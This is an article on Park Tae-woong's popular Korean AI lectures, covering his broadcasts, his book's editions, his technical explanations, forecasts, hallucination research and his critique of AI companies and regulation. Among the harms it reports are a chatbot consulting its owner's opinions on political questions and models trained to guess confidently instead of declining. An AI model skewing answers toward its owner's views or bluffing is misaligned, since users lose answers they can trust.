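# Park Tae-woong's AI lectures on Korean broadcasts, YouTube and podcasts

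## Who Park Tae-woong is, where the lectures appear and who hears them

Park Tae-woong (박태웅) is a South Korean internet executive and author who explains artificial intelligence to people without technical training. He lectures on talk shows, on educational television and in public halls, and has written a book, *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture*, which has had three editions since 2023. The lectures cover how systems such as ChatGPT work, what harm they may do, who runs the companies that build them and how the Korean state ought to respond. Their stated aim is AI literacy, which means understanding how AI works and affects society well enough to use it and judge policy on it. Some of the lectures air on the programmes of Kim Ou-joon, one of the most openly partisan broadcasters in the country.

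Park's background is in business. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangsan District in Gwangju to Host Special Lecture by Park Taeung*, a notice from June 2025, lists vice-presidencies at Empas, an early Korean search portal, at KTH, an internet subsidiary of the telecoms company KT, and at Open Cyber University, an online university. Park then chaired the board of Hanbit Media, a publisher of computing books, and was already using that title in 2021. None of these is a research post. Park's authority comes from having watched several waves of technology arrive as a manager and from reading the papers on AI.

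He also chairs the Nokseo Forum. *Nokseo* is Korean for green paper, a public document that sets out policy questions for open discussion before a government decides. Park would like Korean governments to write more of them.

Park's interest in government predates his interest in chatbots. In 2021 he published *눈 떠보니 선진국* (roughly "We Woke Up in an Advanced Country"), which grew out of columns for the online newspaper iNews24. In it he argued that Korea had caught up with the countries it used to copy and now had to work out for itself what its problems were. The sixth and last lecture of his 2025 AI book reverses the earlier title, with suggestions for how not to wake up in a backward country.

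### Kim Ou-joon's shows

Kim Ou-joon founded *Ddanzi Ilbo*, a satirical online newspaper, in 1998 and became widely known in 2011 for a podcast that mocked the conservative president Lee Myung-bak. From 2016 he presented *News Factory*, a weekday morning current affairs programme on TBS, a radio station that depended on money from the city of Seoul. Conservatives on the city council considered the programme a misuse of that money, and in November 2022 they voted to end the station's city funding starting in 2024. Kim left TBS at the end of 2022 and restarted the programme on YouTube in January 2023 as *겸손은힘들다 뉴스공장* ("Humility Is Hard News Factory"). He also has a YouTube talk show, *다스뵈이다* (*Das Voida*), which began in 2017.

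Kim kept his audience after the move. The blogger 가온샘 (2023), in *How YouTube became a force for free speech in South Korea*, reposted a CNN report that ranked the new programme as the country's most watched daily live show on YouTube. CNN called Kim openly partisan, and Kim did not dispute this. He said he wanted to offset what he saw as a bias towards the conservative government of the day. That government fell in 2025, and the Democratic Party, which Kim's audience mostly favours, won the presidency that June.

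CNN's ranking measures Kim's audience in the spring of 2023, and Park's should not be assumed to be the same. A long morning programme has many guests, and people who tune in for the politics may leave before the part about language models, or may come back later for that part alone. The dates, lengths and view counts of Park's own segments with Kim have yet to be established. Until they are, Kim's ranking shows at most that Park has appeared on a programme with a very large audience.

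### Educational television and the lecture hall

In March 2025 Park was the guest on episode 24 of *취미는 과학* ("Science Is My Hobby"), a talk show on the public educational broadcaster EBS in which the rapper and television presenter Defconn puts questions to scientists. Video Highlight's *AI 특이점, 5년 안에 온다고?*, a machine-made summary of the extended cut on YouTube, also reproduces EBS's description and timeline. The hosts said they had found AI a hard topic to prepare because it moved so fast, so they had invited someone who followed it. Towards the end they talked about returning to the subject periodically.

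The extended cut runs for a little over 46 minutes. According to its timeline, Park and the hosts spend nearly nine minutes on the "singularity" of the title, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) and what counts as intelligence. They spend about four minutes on hallucination, which is when language models produce fluent, plausible statements that are false. Robots and the case for giving AI a body take up six minutes, the effects on society seven, and the state of AI development in Korea 70 seconds.

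That last figure contrasts with the book, which devotes a whole lecture to Korean policy. People who know Park only from EBS have heard him explain the technology clearly and raise some worries about inequality, but have heard little of his criticism of government.

EBS offered a replay of the episode on its website and pointed viewers to three streaming services, Wavve, Tving and Watcha. The broadcast also publicized *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture 2025*, because EBS ran a draw in which anyone who left a comment between 15 and 20 March could win a copy. Neither the summary nor EBS's description includes a view count, and a television rating would not count people who watched online.

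Local governments also book Park. Gwangsan, a district of the south-western city of Gwangju, announced a lecture for officials and residents at its district office on 30 June 2025. The lecture was to approach AI from the humanities as well as policy, industry and ethics. According to Asia Business Daily's *Taeung Park, Chairman of Noksuh Forum, to Give 'AI Lecture' in Jangseong*, the nearby rural county of Jangseong invited Park to speak on 17 July in its public lecture series, the Jangseong Academy. That lecture was to explain how AI works, then discuss its effects on society and how people should prepare.

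Both notices appeared before the event, so they give no attendance figures. The venues, a hall in a district office and the small theatre of a county arts centre, hold a tiny fraction of the audience a popular video reaches. Three o'clock on a Monday suits retired people and civil servants, whose employer is the host. A room of local officials may matter more than its size suggests to a lecturer who wants to change how the state handles AI.

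### Three editions of one book

The book is the fullest version of the lectures and the easiest to date. The first edition came out in 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and Korean bookshops were filling with books about it. According to the publisher's text, translated on the bookseller Librairie Coréenne's page *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture 2025*, the first edition explains terms such as "parameter", "token" and "transformer" in a way a teenager could follow. It was selected as an outstanding educational book for young readers in 2023, though the publisher does not name who selected it.

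The second edition, *AI Lecture 2025*, is dated 30 September 2024 and has 420 pages, which the publisher says makes it more than twice as thick as the first. The first of its six lectures sets out six trends, including AI as an operating system, AI as a partner at work and humanoid robots. The next two explain language models and what they can do. The fourth covers harms and the conduct of AI companies, the fifth covers ethics and law around the world, and the sixth covers Korea. A passage on OpenAI's secrecy in the fourth lecture is on page 239, so harms, law and Korean policy fill at least 180 of the 420 pages.

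A third edition, *AI Lecture 2026*, followed in early 2026. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 폭주시대, 인간은 어떻게 중심을 잡아야 할까*, a new-book notice for the technology site ZDNet Korea, that the book begins by reviewing which of the previous edition's six forecasts have come true. Few popular books on AI do this, and it helps readers track how accurate the forecasts are. The new edition also has more on Korea, including the project to build Korean foundation models, public procurement and the school curriculum.

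Kim warmly calls Park an "AI sage" and marvels that a new edition was ready so soon. The publisher had already used "IT sage" in its text for the previous edition. New-book notices often stay close to the publisher's material, so the praise is better evidence of Park's standing in the trade than of critical examination.

The book's readership is harder to estimate. The publisher calls it a bestseller and says readers voted it the best book on AI in 2024, but gives no sales figures or chart position. Three editions in about three years suggest steady demand, though they are weaker evidence than they would be for a novel, because a book about AI goes stale within a year and needs updating to keep selling. Park also chairs the board of Hanbit Media, a sister company of the publisher, Hanbit Biz, and may therefore find it easier than most authors to get a new edition.

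In a March 2025 review titled *박태웅의 AI 강의 2025*, the reader recur gave Park's book three stars out of five, called it a very good introduction and singled out the policy proposals as something other AI books lack. The reviewer came away more worried than hopeful about AI, and added that worry from an ordinary person like themselves would change nothing. This is only one reader's remark, but it bears on AI literacy as the book conceives it, because being able to judge policy is of limited use to people who think their judgement makes no difference.

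### Does Park reach only one political camp?

Conservative voters have little reason to tune in to Kim Ou-joon's morning programme. If most people encounter Park on Kim's programmes, the lectures reach mainly one side of Korean politics, and the other side may come to see AI regulation as another of Kim's causes. This could happen even if Park says nothing partisan, because audiences judge a guest partly by the host. Before June 2025, Park's criticism of government policy would also have sounded much like the rest of the programme.

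The EBS episode is the best evidence that Park also reaches people who have no political reason to listen to him, since EBS is not affiliated with a party and the programme is about science. The book's selection for young readers also supports this, because the book was recommended to schools and families whatever their politics. So does the coverage in ZDNet Korea, whose readers come for industry news.

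The municipal lectures are also evidence against the objection, but weaker evidence than they first appear. Gwangju and the surrounding province of South Jeolla, which includes Jangseong, are the heartland of the Democratic Party. About 85% of voters in each chose its candidate, Lee Jae-myung, in the June 2025 presidential election. The lectures there are open to everyone and carry no party label, but most of the audience probably voted for Lee. An invitation from Daegu or North Gyeongsang, the conservative strongholds in the south-east, would be much stronger evidence.

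So the objection is wrong if it means that Park speaks only to Kim's public, but it may well be right that most of his audience comes from there. Settling that would take view counts for the segments with Kim and for EBS, and ideally a survey of who watches each. How much it matters depends on what the lectures are for. A Democratic voter benefits from learning why chatbots make things up, whether or not conservatives watch. But green papers ask people who disagree to discuss the same questions before the government decides, and for that Park needs to reach conservatives too.

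## How the lectures explain what AI is and where it is going

Park's 2025 book opens with television. Its first headings, in Librairie Coréenne's translation, include "The medium is the message", a slogan of the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, and one about TV being more than a radio with a monitor attached. According to a line that recur copied from the same pages, the mass media created the masses. Park presumably means that AI will change the people who use it, and that anyone who sees ChatGPT as just a better search engine will miss most of the change.

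### From cat pictures to ChatGPT

The technical explanation begins in the second lecture with the Monte Carlo algorithm, which estimates an answer from many random trials. To estimate pi, for example, a computer can scatter points at random over a square with a circle inside it and calculate the share that land in the circle. More points tend to give a better estimate, but it is still an estimate. The example helps readers who think of computers as calculators understand that a chatbot's answers are only probably right.

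Park then asks the reader to find the cat picture. Teachers of machine learning often use this example because nobody can write rules that pick out every cat. Some cats have folded ears, some have no tail, and a fox meets most of the obvious conditions. Engineers therefore let a program learn from examples. It guesses whether each of thousands of labelled photographs shows a cat. After a wrong guess, it uses a method the engineers wrote to slightly adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its guesses. Eventually it can pick out cats in photographs that were not among the examples. In a heading, Park describes the general idea as AI finding hidden patterns.

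ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which applies the same idea to text by training on very large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. ChatGPT picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, lets the model weigh all the earlier tokens at each step, so a pronoun late in a paragraph can connect to a name at the start. OpenAI then trained the model further on people's ratings of its answers. Without that step, it might respond to a question by adding more questions like it.

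"Hidden patterns" is a good simplification for a beginner. It needs no mathematics, and it shows why the choice of training material matters so much. But it leaves out the later training, which has become far more important since the book appeared. AI companies now reward a model when its answer passes a check, for instance when its code runs or its sum is correct. A model trained this way can find methods that appear nowhere in its training text. Someone who knows only the cat example will struggle to see how AI could prove new theorems in 2026.

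### Good at hard things, bad at easy ones

Park next asks why ChatGPT does difficult things well and easy things badly. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed the same pattern in earlier computers, which could play a decent game of draughts but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Similarly, early language models could write a sonnet but miscounted the letters in "strawberry", partly because they process tokens rather than letters.

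A later heading, on why AI is both incredibly smart and shockingly dumb, closely follows the title of a 2023 TED talk by the computer scientist Yejin Choi. In the talk, Choi told GPT-4 that five pieces of clothing took five hours to dry in the sun and asked how long thirty would take, and GPT-4 answered thirty hours. The question resembles thousands of school problems in which the numbers should be multiplied, and GPT-4 treated it as one of them.

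Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, is one remedy. A model that must answer at once has to get from question to answer in a single prediction. If it writes out intermediate steps, each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised a model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. In September 2024, the month the book was published, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason this way without being told to. The strawberry and laundry examples are now dated, since current models rarely fail on them.

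Park then asks whether such a system has intelligence at all. One heading describes GPT-4 as the beginning of artificial general intelligence, as Microsoft researchers suggested in a 2023 paper. Another separates speaking from thinking, a distinction some cognitive scientists use to argue that fluent language is poor evidence of thought. The next describes AI as a completely different form of intelligence, almost the same words the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton used in a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*. The phrase lets Park avoid ranking AI on a human scale, on which it would seem brilliant at some times and foolish at others. It also discourages readers from assuming that a system that writes like a person will make the same kinds of mistakes.

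### The six trends

The first of the book's six trends is AI as an operating system. Park expects nearly all software to connect to AI, much as PC programs run on Windows. The second is an interface that understands context, so that people no longer have to sort files or search for information. On the EBS programme, the speakers imagined smart glasses that adjust to the wearer's needs and a system that patients could ask about their prescriptions. The third is AI as a partner that helps with every kind of work, and the fourth is multimodal AI, which handles text, images, video and sound together. These four trends overlap a good deal, since a single assistant that could see the user's screen, hear the user speak and operate the user's programs would fit all four.

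The fifth trend is that models are becoming cheaper, faster and smaller, until a personal assistant can run on a phone. Park's argument is mostly about cost. The book reports that Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and enough electricity for thousands of homes to train its model Llama 3.1, and concludes that it is hard to cover such costs with revenue.

Two figures in this part of the book need correcting. Park repeats a report that ChatGPT cost 3.7 trillion won (about $2.7 billion) to train. Asked in 2023 whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more, but outside estimates for a single model of that period were nowhere near billions of dollars. Park also writes that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, performs about as well as GPT-4 at less than a third of the size, since GPT-4 is thought to have 1.8 trillion. OpenAI has never confirmed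 that number, and the leak it comes from also described GPT-4 as using only about 280 billion parameters for each token. If that is right, Llama 3.1 does more computation per token than GPT-4. Models have still become more capable for their size, and ones that run on a laptop now do things that needed a data centre in 2023.

Park's sixth trend is humanoid robots, which the publisher expected to become mainstream. In the 2026 edition, Park asks whether they have opened the factory door. 김, reviewing that edition for ZDNet Korea, wrote that AI had already become an operating system and a partner and was now entering factories, hospitals and living rooms in humanoid form. That overstated the robots' progress. *JP모건 "2030년 美 휴머노이드 최대 40만대"…상용화 문턱에서 벌어지는 미·중 대리전* (유, 2026) described the industry that November as still on the threshold of commercial use. Chinese start-ups such as Agibot and Unitree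 were shipping the most robots, but much of the performance was for show and the companies were short of training data. JPMorgan forecast at most 400,000 humanoids in the United States in 2030.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Park gives a reason for building humanoids that is unrelated to factory work. According to the book, some AI scientists believe that AI must have a body to be truly intelligent, because a body lets it acquire a model of the world, which it can use to predict what will happen if it acts. Children build such a model by dropping spoons and pushing cups off tables. People rarely bother to write down that a cup pushed off a table will fall, so on this view, a system that learns only from text will always have gaps in its common sense.

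The EBS episode included the same argument and connected it to investment in humanoids by Google, Tesla and Hyundai. It then discussed Cosmos, an Nvidia platform that simulates physical environments so that robots can train in virtual factories. Cosmos complicates the argument, because if a robot can learn about falling cups in a simulation, then AI needs the chance to act and observe the result, but a virtual body may be enough. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees that text is not enough, but emphasizes sight. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 were trained on.

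Whether intelligence requires a body depends largely on what counts as intelligence. The programme's definition of AGI covers only *intellectual* tasks, and loading a dishwasher is not obviously one. Language models without bodies have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence in general requires a body. The argument is much stronger for physical common sense, and the shortage of training data that 유 describes suggests that machines still lack the experience a toddler picks up in everyday life.

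### Twenty minutes of television

On EBS, Park had about twenty minutes to cover the core of this. The hosts first asked why people talked about a "singularity" and not an "AI revolution". According to Video Highlight, Park blamed marketing, saying that "Fourth Industrial Revolution" had crowded out the other terms. Korean viewers would have known the phrase well, since their government had set up a presidential committee on it in 2017.

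The programme defined the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, and Park said many experts expected it as early as 2030. This definition confuses the singularity with human-level AI (AGI), and 2030 fits the forecasts for AGI much better. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the term "singularity", predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, when people merge with far more powerful machines, in 2045.

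The phrase "many experts" also described the heads of AI companies better than researchers at large. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. On average, the researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But that date was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before, so Park was at least passing on forecasts that the field was moving towards.

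Park then explained two advantages digital minds have over people in learning. First, they can share what they have stored. People have to learn most things individually, and most of an expert's expertise is lost when they die, but once one AI system reaches the level of an Einstein, later ones can start from there. The second advantage is speed. The programme's example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Hinton makes much the same case for why digital intelligence may overtake biological intelligence.

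Both advantages have limits that a short broadcast leaves out. Copying a model copies everything it has learned, but ChatGPT does not learn a fact from one user and immediately pass it on to all the others. Developers have to collect new data and train the model again. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games because the rules of Go determine who has won. In mathematics, software can check every line of a proof, but there is no comparable automatic check for how well a school is run.

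The episode also described five stages on the way to AGI. OpenAI drew up such a scale in 2024: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems; agents, which carry out tasks; innovators, which come up with something new; and organisations, which do the work of a whole company. The episode also included the claim that AI in March 2025 stood between reasoning and agency. Video Highlight attributes both the stages and this claim only to "the speaker", who may have been Park or one of the scientists on the panel.

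### Can hallucination be removed?

One heading in the book calls hallucination "a good lie", and EBS's timeline also refers to AI's lies. The word is vivid but misleading, because a liar intends to deceive. 김 (2025), a Korea University professor (not the ZDNet reviewer), instead compares the model to a professor who likes to show off and, when asked about something outside the subject, pieces together a plausible answer from whatever information is available. 김 argues that such errors are natural in a model that learned from limited information.

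Park goes further in the book, comparing hallucination to one side of a coin and doubting that anyone can eliminate it. Park acknowledges, though, that GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated noticeably less than the original ChatGPT and that the rate was still falling. *챗GPT 등장 이후 인공지능 환각 연구의 문헌 검토* (박 and 이, 2024) counted 654 computer science papers with "hallucination" in the abstract between December 2022 and January 2024. The main approaches to reducing it included further training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and combining automatic checks with human ones. The EBS discussion emphasised filtering the training data, especially for medical uses.

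The best test of Park's claim is an OpenAI paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025). It proves that a model that has just been trained on text will make some errors even if the text contains none. For example, no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so the model can only learn the date from the text, and a single mention is rarely enough. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This part of the paper supports Park's claim.

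But they also argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Models rarely do because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy, as it is in a multiple-choice exam. OpenAI compared two of its small models on a test of short factual questions. The older one declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer one declined 52% and got 26% wrong.

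Other researchers have claimed to prove Park's view that hallucination cannot be eliminated. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) showed that no language model can answer every computable question correctly. But the paper counts any answer other than the correct one as a hallucination, even an honest "I don't know". The proof does not show that models must keep producing fluent, plausible falsehoods, which is what hallucination ordinarily means.

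Park is therefore right that a model that has to answer everything will hallucinate, but he is too pessimistic about one that may refuse. Allowing refusals still involves a trade-off. The newer OpenAI model gave slightly fewer correct answers than the older one (22% against 24%), and a chatbot that declined half of its users' questions would soon lose them. No widely used chatbot is free of hallucinations, so Park's advice that users check what matters is still good.

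### Did AI reach most software by the end of 2025?

On page 26 of the book, Park predicted that by the end of 2025 more software would probably be connected to AI than not. He deserves credit for giving a date, but the forecast is hard to check because nobody keeps a register of the world's software, and "connected" could mean anything from a chat button to a program that AI can operate by itself.

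The forecast came true if it meant the programs that office workers use most. By early 2025 Microsoft and Google had both built AI assistants into their standard office subscriptions. It almost certainly did not come true for software as a whole. The closest thing yet to Park's operating system is probably the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other programs. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, released it in late 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft soon adopted it. A year later Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public servers using the standard, while Apple's App Store alone offers nearly two million apps. Some of those apps connect to AI in other ways, but many are torch apps, parking apps and abandoned games that probably don't use AI at all.

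The research firm Gartner estimated in August 2025 that fewer than 5% of business applications contained an AI agent built for a particular task, and expected 40% to have one by the end of 2026. Companies also adopted AI more slowly than Park's account suggests. In late 2025, fewer than one in five American firms told the Census Bureau that they were using it. Park was right about the direction of change but expected it too early, unless applications with a chat button are counted.

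### How far up the five stages has AI climbed?

"Between reasoning and agent" was a fair description of AI in March 2025. OpenAI's o1 had been out for six months. Agents that could edit a codebase or use a web browser had appeared during 2024, but they still made many mistakes. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon that month was about an hour.

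It did not stay accurate for long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. A system that can finish several days' work on its own is an agent by any reasonable standard, even if it fails at half of such tasks.

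AI has also done the work of the fourth stage. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

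There are early signs of the fifth stage. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents turned a proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer could check in 24 days. People at the company directed the agents, so the project was closer to a large team with human managers than to an organisation run by AI.

The five stages make a confusing subject easy to remember, and they gave EBS viewers a way to fit later AI news into a larger picture. Their weakness is that they seem to imply that AI finishes one stage before it starts the next. In practice, AI became an innovator in mathematics while it was still an unreliable agent in many offices and a clumsy one in a kitchen. A viewer who relied on the stages would have expected reliable assistants before great theorems. Park's older lesson, that AI does hard things well and easy things badly, was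 a better guide to what happened.

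## What the lectures say about AI's dangers and the companies behind it

Park titled the fourth lecture of the 2025 book "Pandora's Box Opened". Most of the harms it covers follow from how models learn, which he describes in the second lecture. If a model picks up whatever patterns its training text contains, it matters who wrote the text, who owns it and who can afford the computers.

### Bad data, bad answers

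One heading covers faulty learning that reproduces discrimination. Amazon trained a hiring program on ten years of job applications, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", though nobody had told it to prefer men. Reuters revealed this in 2018, after Amazon had abandoned the project. Deleting the word would not have been enough to remove the bias, because a program can infer an applicant's sex from a college, a hobby or a turn of phrase.

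In Korea, the start-up Scatter Lab withdrew Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in January 2021 after it insulted lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab had trained it on private messages that people had uploaded to another of the company's apps. The privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000) because those people had not agreed to this use.

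Another heading, "Contaminated data, contaminated results", applies to the text that models produce. People post it online, and developers collect it to train the next model. Common phrases become more common, rare ones disappear and errors get copied. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the previous model's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

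Developers do not have to work that way, because they still have the older human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models did not collapse when the researchers added machine-written text to the original data instead of replacing it. Contamination is therefore more likely to be a setback than a catastrophe, though it will hurt some companies more than others. Companies that copied the web before ChatGPT's release already have plenty of clean text. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, treats access to such text as a legal question.

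### The end of search

Park pairs "the disappearance of the original" with "the end of the search". A search engine sends readers to the page where somebody first reported or explained something, and the page's owner earns money from their visits. A chatbot gives the answer itself. If the owner loses that income and stops writing, the chatbot eventually has nothing new to summarise.

Readers have already begun to click less. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches where Google showed an AI summary and in 15% of searches where it did not. Some of the gap may arise because Google is more likely to show a summary when the question is simple. It is less clear how many writers have stopped writing as a result of readers clicking less.

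The lecture's last heading covers the right to be forgotten and copyright infringement. European law lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, which is simple enough in a database. A language model has no single entry to delete, because training spreads what it learns about a person across billions of parameters. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the data, but that is expensive, so companies usually block answers that contain the data and leave the model unchanged.

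In his heading on copyright, Park assumes violations that courts are still considering. In January 2025 Korea's three main terrestrial broadcasters sued Naver, the country's largest search company, for training its AI on their news. That June an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

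### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Water is the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes. Training a large model is a similar expense because the developer pays for it before the model has any customers.

The Asia Business Daily published extracts from the 2023 edition as *An AI Lecture That Couldn't Be Easier*. In them, Park argues that models improve as computing power, data and parameters grow, and that differences in design matter much less, so companies try to outspend one another as if in an arms race. He writes that ChatGPT trained on 5 trillion documents, a figure that is far too high. OpenAI trained GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, on about 300 billion tokens.

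The EBS panel also discussed the strongest evidence against a monopoly, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release in January 2025 of a model that came close to OpenAI's best. DeepSeek put the cost of the main training run behind the model at under $6 million. That figure left out salaries, chips and failed experiments, but it suggested that catching up costs much less than leading. At the end of 2026, at least three American companies are competing for the lead, while Chinese companies give away models that are some months behind. "Monopoly" was therefore too strong a term, but Park was right to worry about concentration, because this oligopoly still shuts out universities and most countries.

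### OpenAI's secrets and Microsoft's ethicists

The lecture's first heading is "Open AI?" OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its research. Park complains that since GPT-4 it has not disclosed the size of its models, the hardware, the training data or the method. Outsiders get only an API, which lets their programs use the model. He contrasts this with Altman's remark that no single company should own this kind of AI.

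Park writes that OpenAI's reason was corporate confidentiality, but OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cited both competition and safety. Critics doubted the safety reason. OpenAI had started sharing less well before GPT-4. Brodsky's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’* dates the change to early 2019 and quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who says outsiders can no longer see into the datasets at all.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and published their size, though not their training data. But the industry as a whole became more secretive. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help to compile, the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also revised the criteria. Secrecy makes the other harms Park describes harder to prove, because an author cannot easily find out whether a model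 was trained on a particular book.

Another of Park's headings is "Microsoft Fires AI Ethics Team", a story the newsletter Platformer broke in March 2023. Microsoft had cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven, then dismissed the rest while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. The dismissed team had helped product designers follow those rules. Park's heading is right about that team, but readers could easily conclude from it that Microsoft had no ethicists left.

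### The unelected super-elite

Park's most distinctive argument comes at the end of the fifth lecture. A few people run the companies that build the leading AI systems, and nobody elected them. These people also hold particular philosophies, of which Park names three:

- Effective altruism, as Lex Fridman defined it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill*, means using evidence and reason to help others as much as possible with one's time and money.
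- Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet.
- Effective accelerationism holds that people should develop technology, and AI above all, as fast as they can and with as few restrictions as possible.

Park argues that the public adopts these ideas without knowing it, so the super-elite may monopolise ideology as well as technology. Park thinks this makes international rules more urgent.

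The weakest step in Park's argument is from the leaders' beliefs to the public's. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok is perhaps the best example in Park's favour. In July 2025 users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and Palestine. But they noticed within days, and the opinions were about current politics rather than the distant future. Park would need to show that chatbots spread longtermism or accelerationism, and that users come to believe these ideas.

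The three philosophies also lead to opposite views on regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks and held them responsible for disasters they failed to guard against. One of its sponsors was the sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from a foundation close to effective altruism. Andreessen Horowitz, the accelerationist Marc Andreessen's investment firm, campaigned against the bill, as did OpenAI and Meta. The governor vetoed it on 29 September, the day before the publication date of Park's book.

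Park's phrase echoes the March 2023 call for a pause in AI development, whose signatories wrote that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The Future of Life Institute, which published the call, shares many of the longtermists' concerns and had received money from Musk. So some of the people whose influence worries Park were asking for the rules he wants.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Leaders who disagree with one another cannot monopolise ideology, but they can still make decisions that nobody else can contest. Blunt argues in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power* that the problem lies more in this power than in the leaders' beliefs. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) puts part of the blame on philosophers. If philosophers' ideas mainly serve as cover, the companies would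 probably behave much the same without them, and regulators should worry more about what executives are free to do than about what they believe.

### Why Park wants binding law

Park does not trust AI companies' voluntary promises. He says the companies sometimes call for regulation and announce their own commitments, but are reluctant to accept the burden when a legislature drafts a law.

The 2023 call for a pause supports this. Its signatories, who included Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory did, and Musk founded an AI company of his own that year. The call was an open letter, published online by the institute that had organised a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, a Californian conference centre, where researchers agreed on a set of AI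 principles. In Librairie Coréenne's translation, Park wrongly describes the call as a second gathering at Asilomar.

Park answers companies that dismiss the risks as science fiction with an argument from a letter by "Professor Hinton and others". In the letter, from August 2024, Hinton, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported SB 1047 and argued that if the risks really are science fiction, companies should not mind taking responsibility for them. The argument works well for liability, since a company pays only if it causes a disaster, but less well for tests, audits and paperwork, which cost money even if the danger is imaginary.

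Korean readers had heard the opposite case from Rob Atkinson, who heads an American technology think tank. Atkinson's column *Korea Needs to Slow Down Regulation, Speed Up Support for AI* (2023) called most of the warnings nonsense and accused governments of panicking. It first ran in The Korea Times. Ten months later, the newspaper's own editorial *EU's AI Act* (2024) was more cautious and called for prudent steps in Seoul against the possible dangers. That September, Russell argued for regulation in person at a forum in Pohang, Korea, according to Daum's *Unregulated AI could trigger disasters, expert warns* (2024).

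### The European example

Park's main example of binding law is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. 郭 explains in *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？* that the Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and imposes strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to disclose that they are machines. The Act leaves most other uses unregulated. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models late in the process, after ChatGPT appeared.

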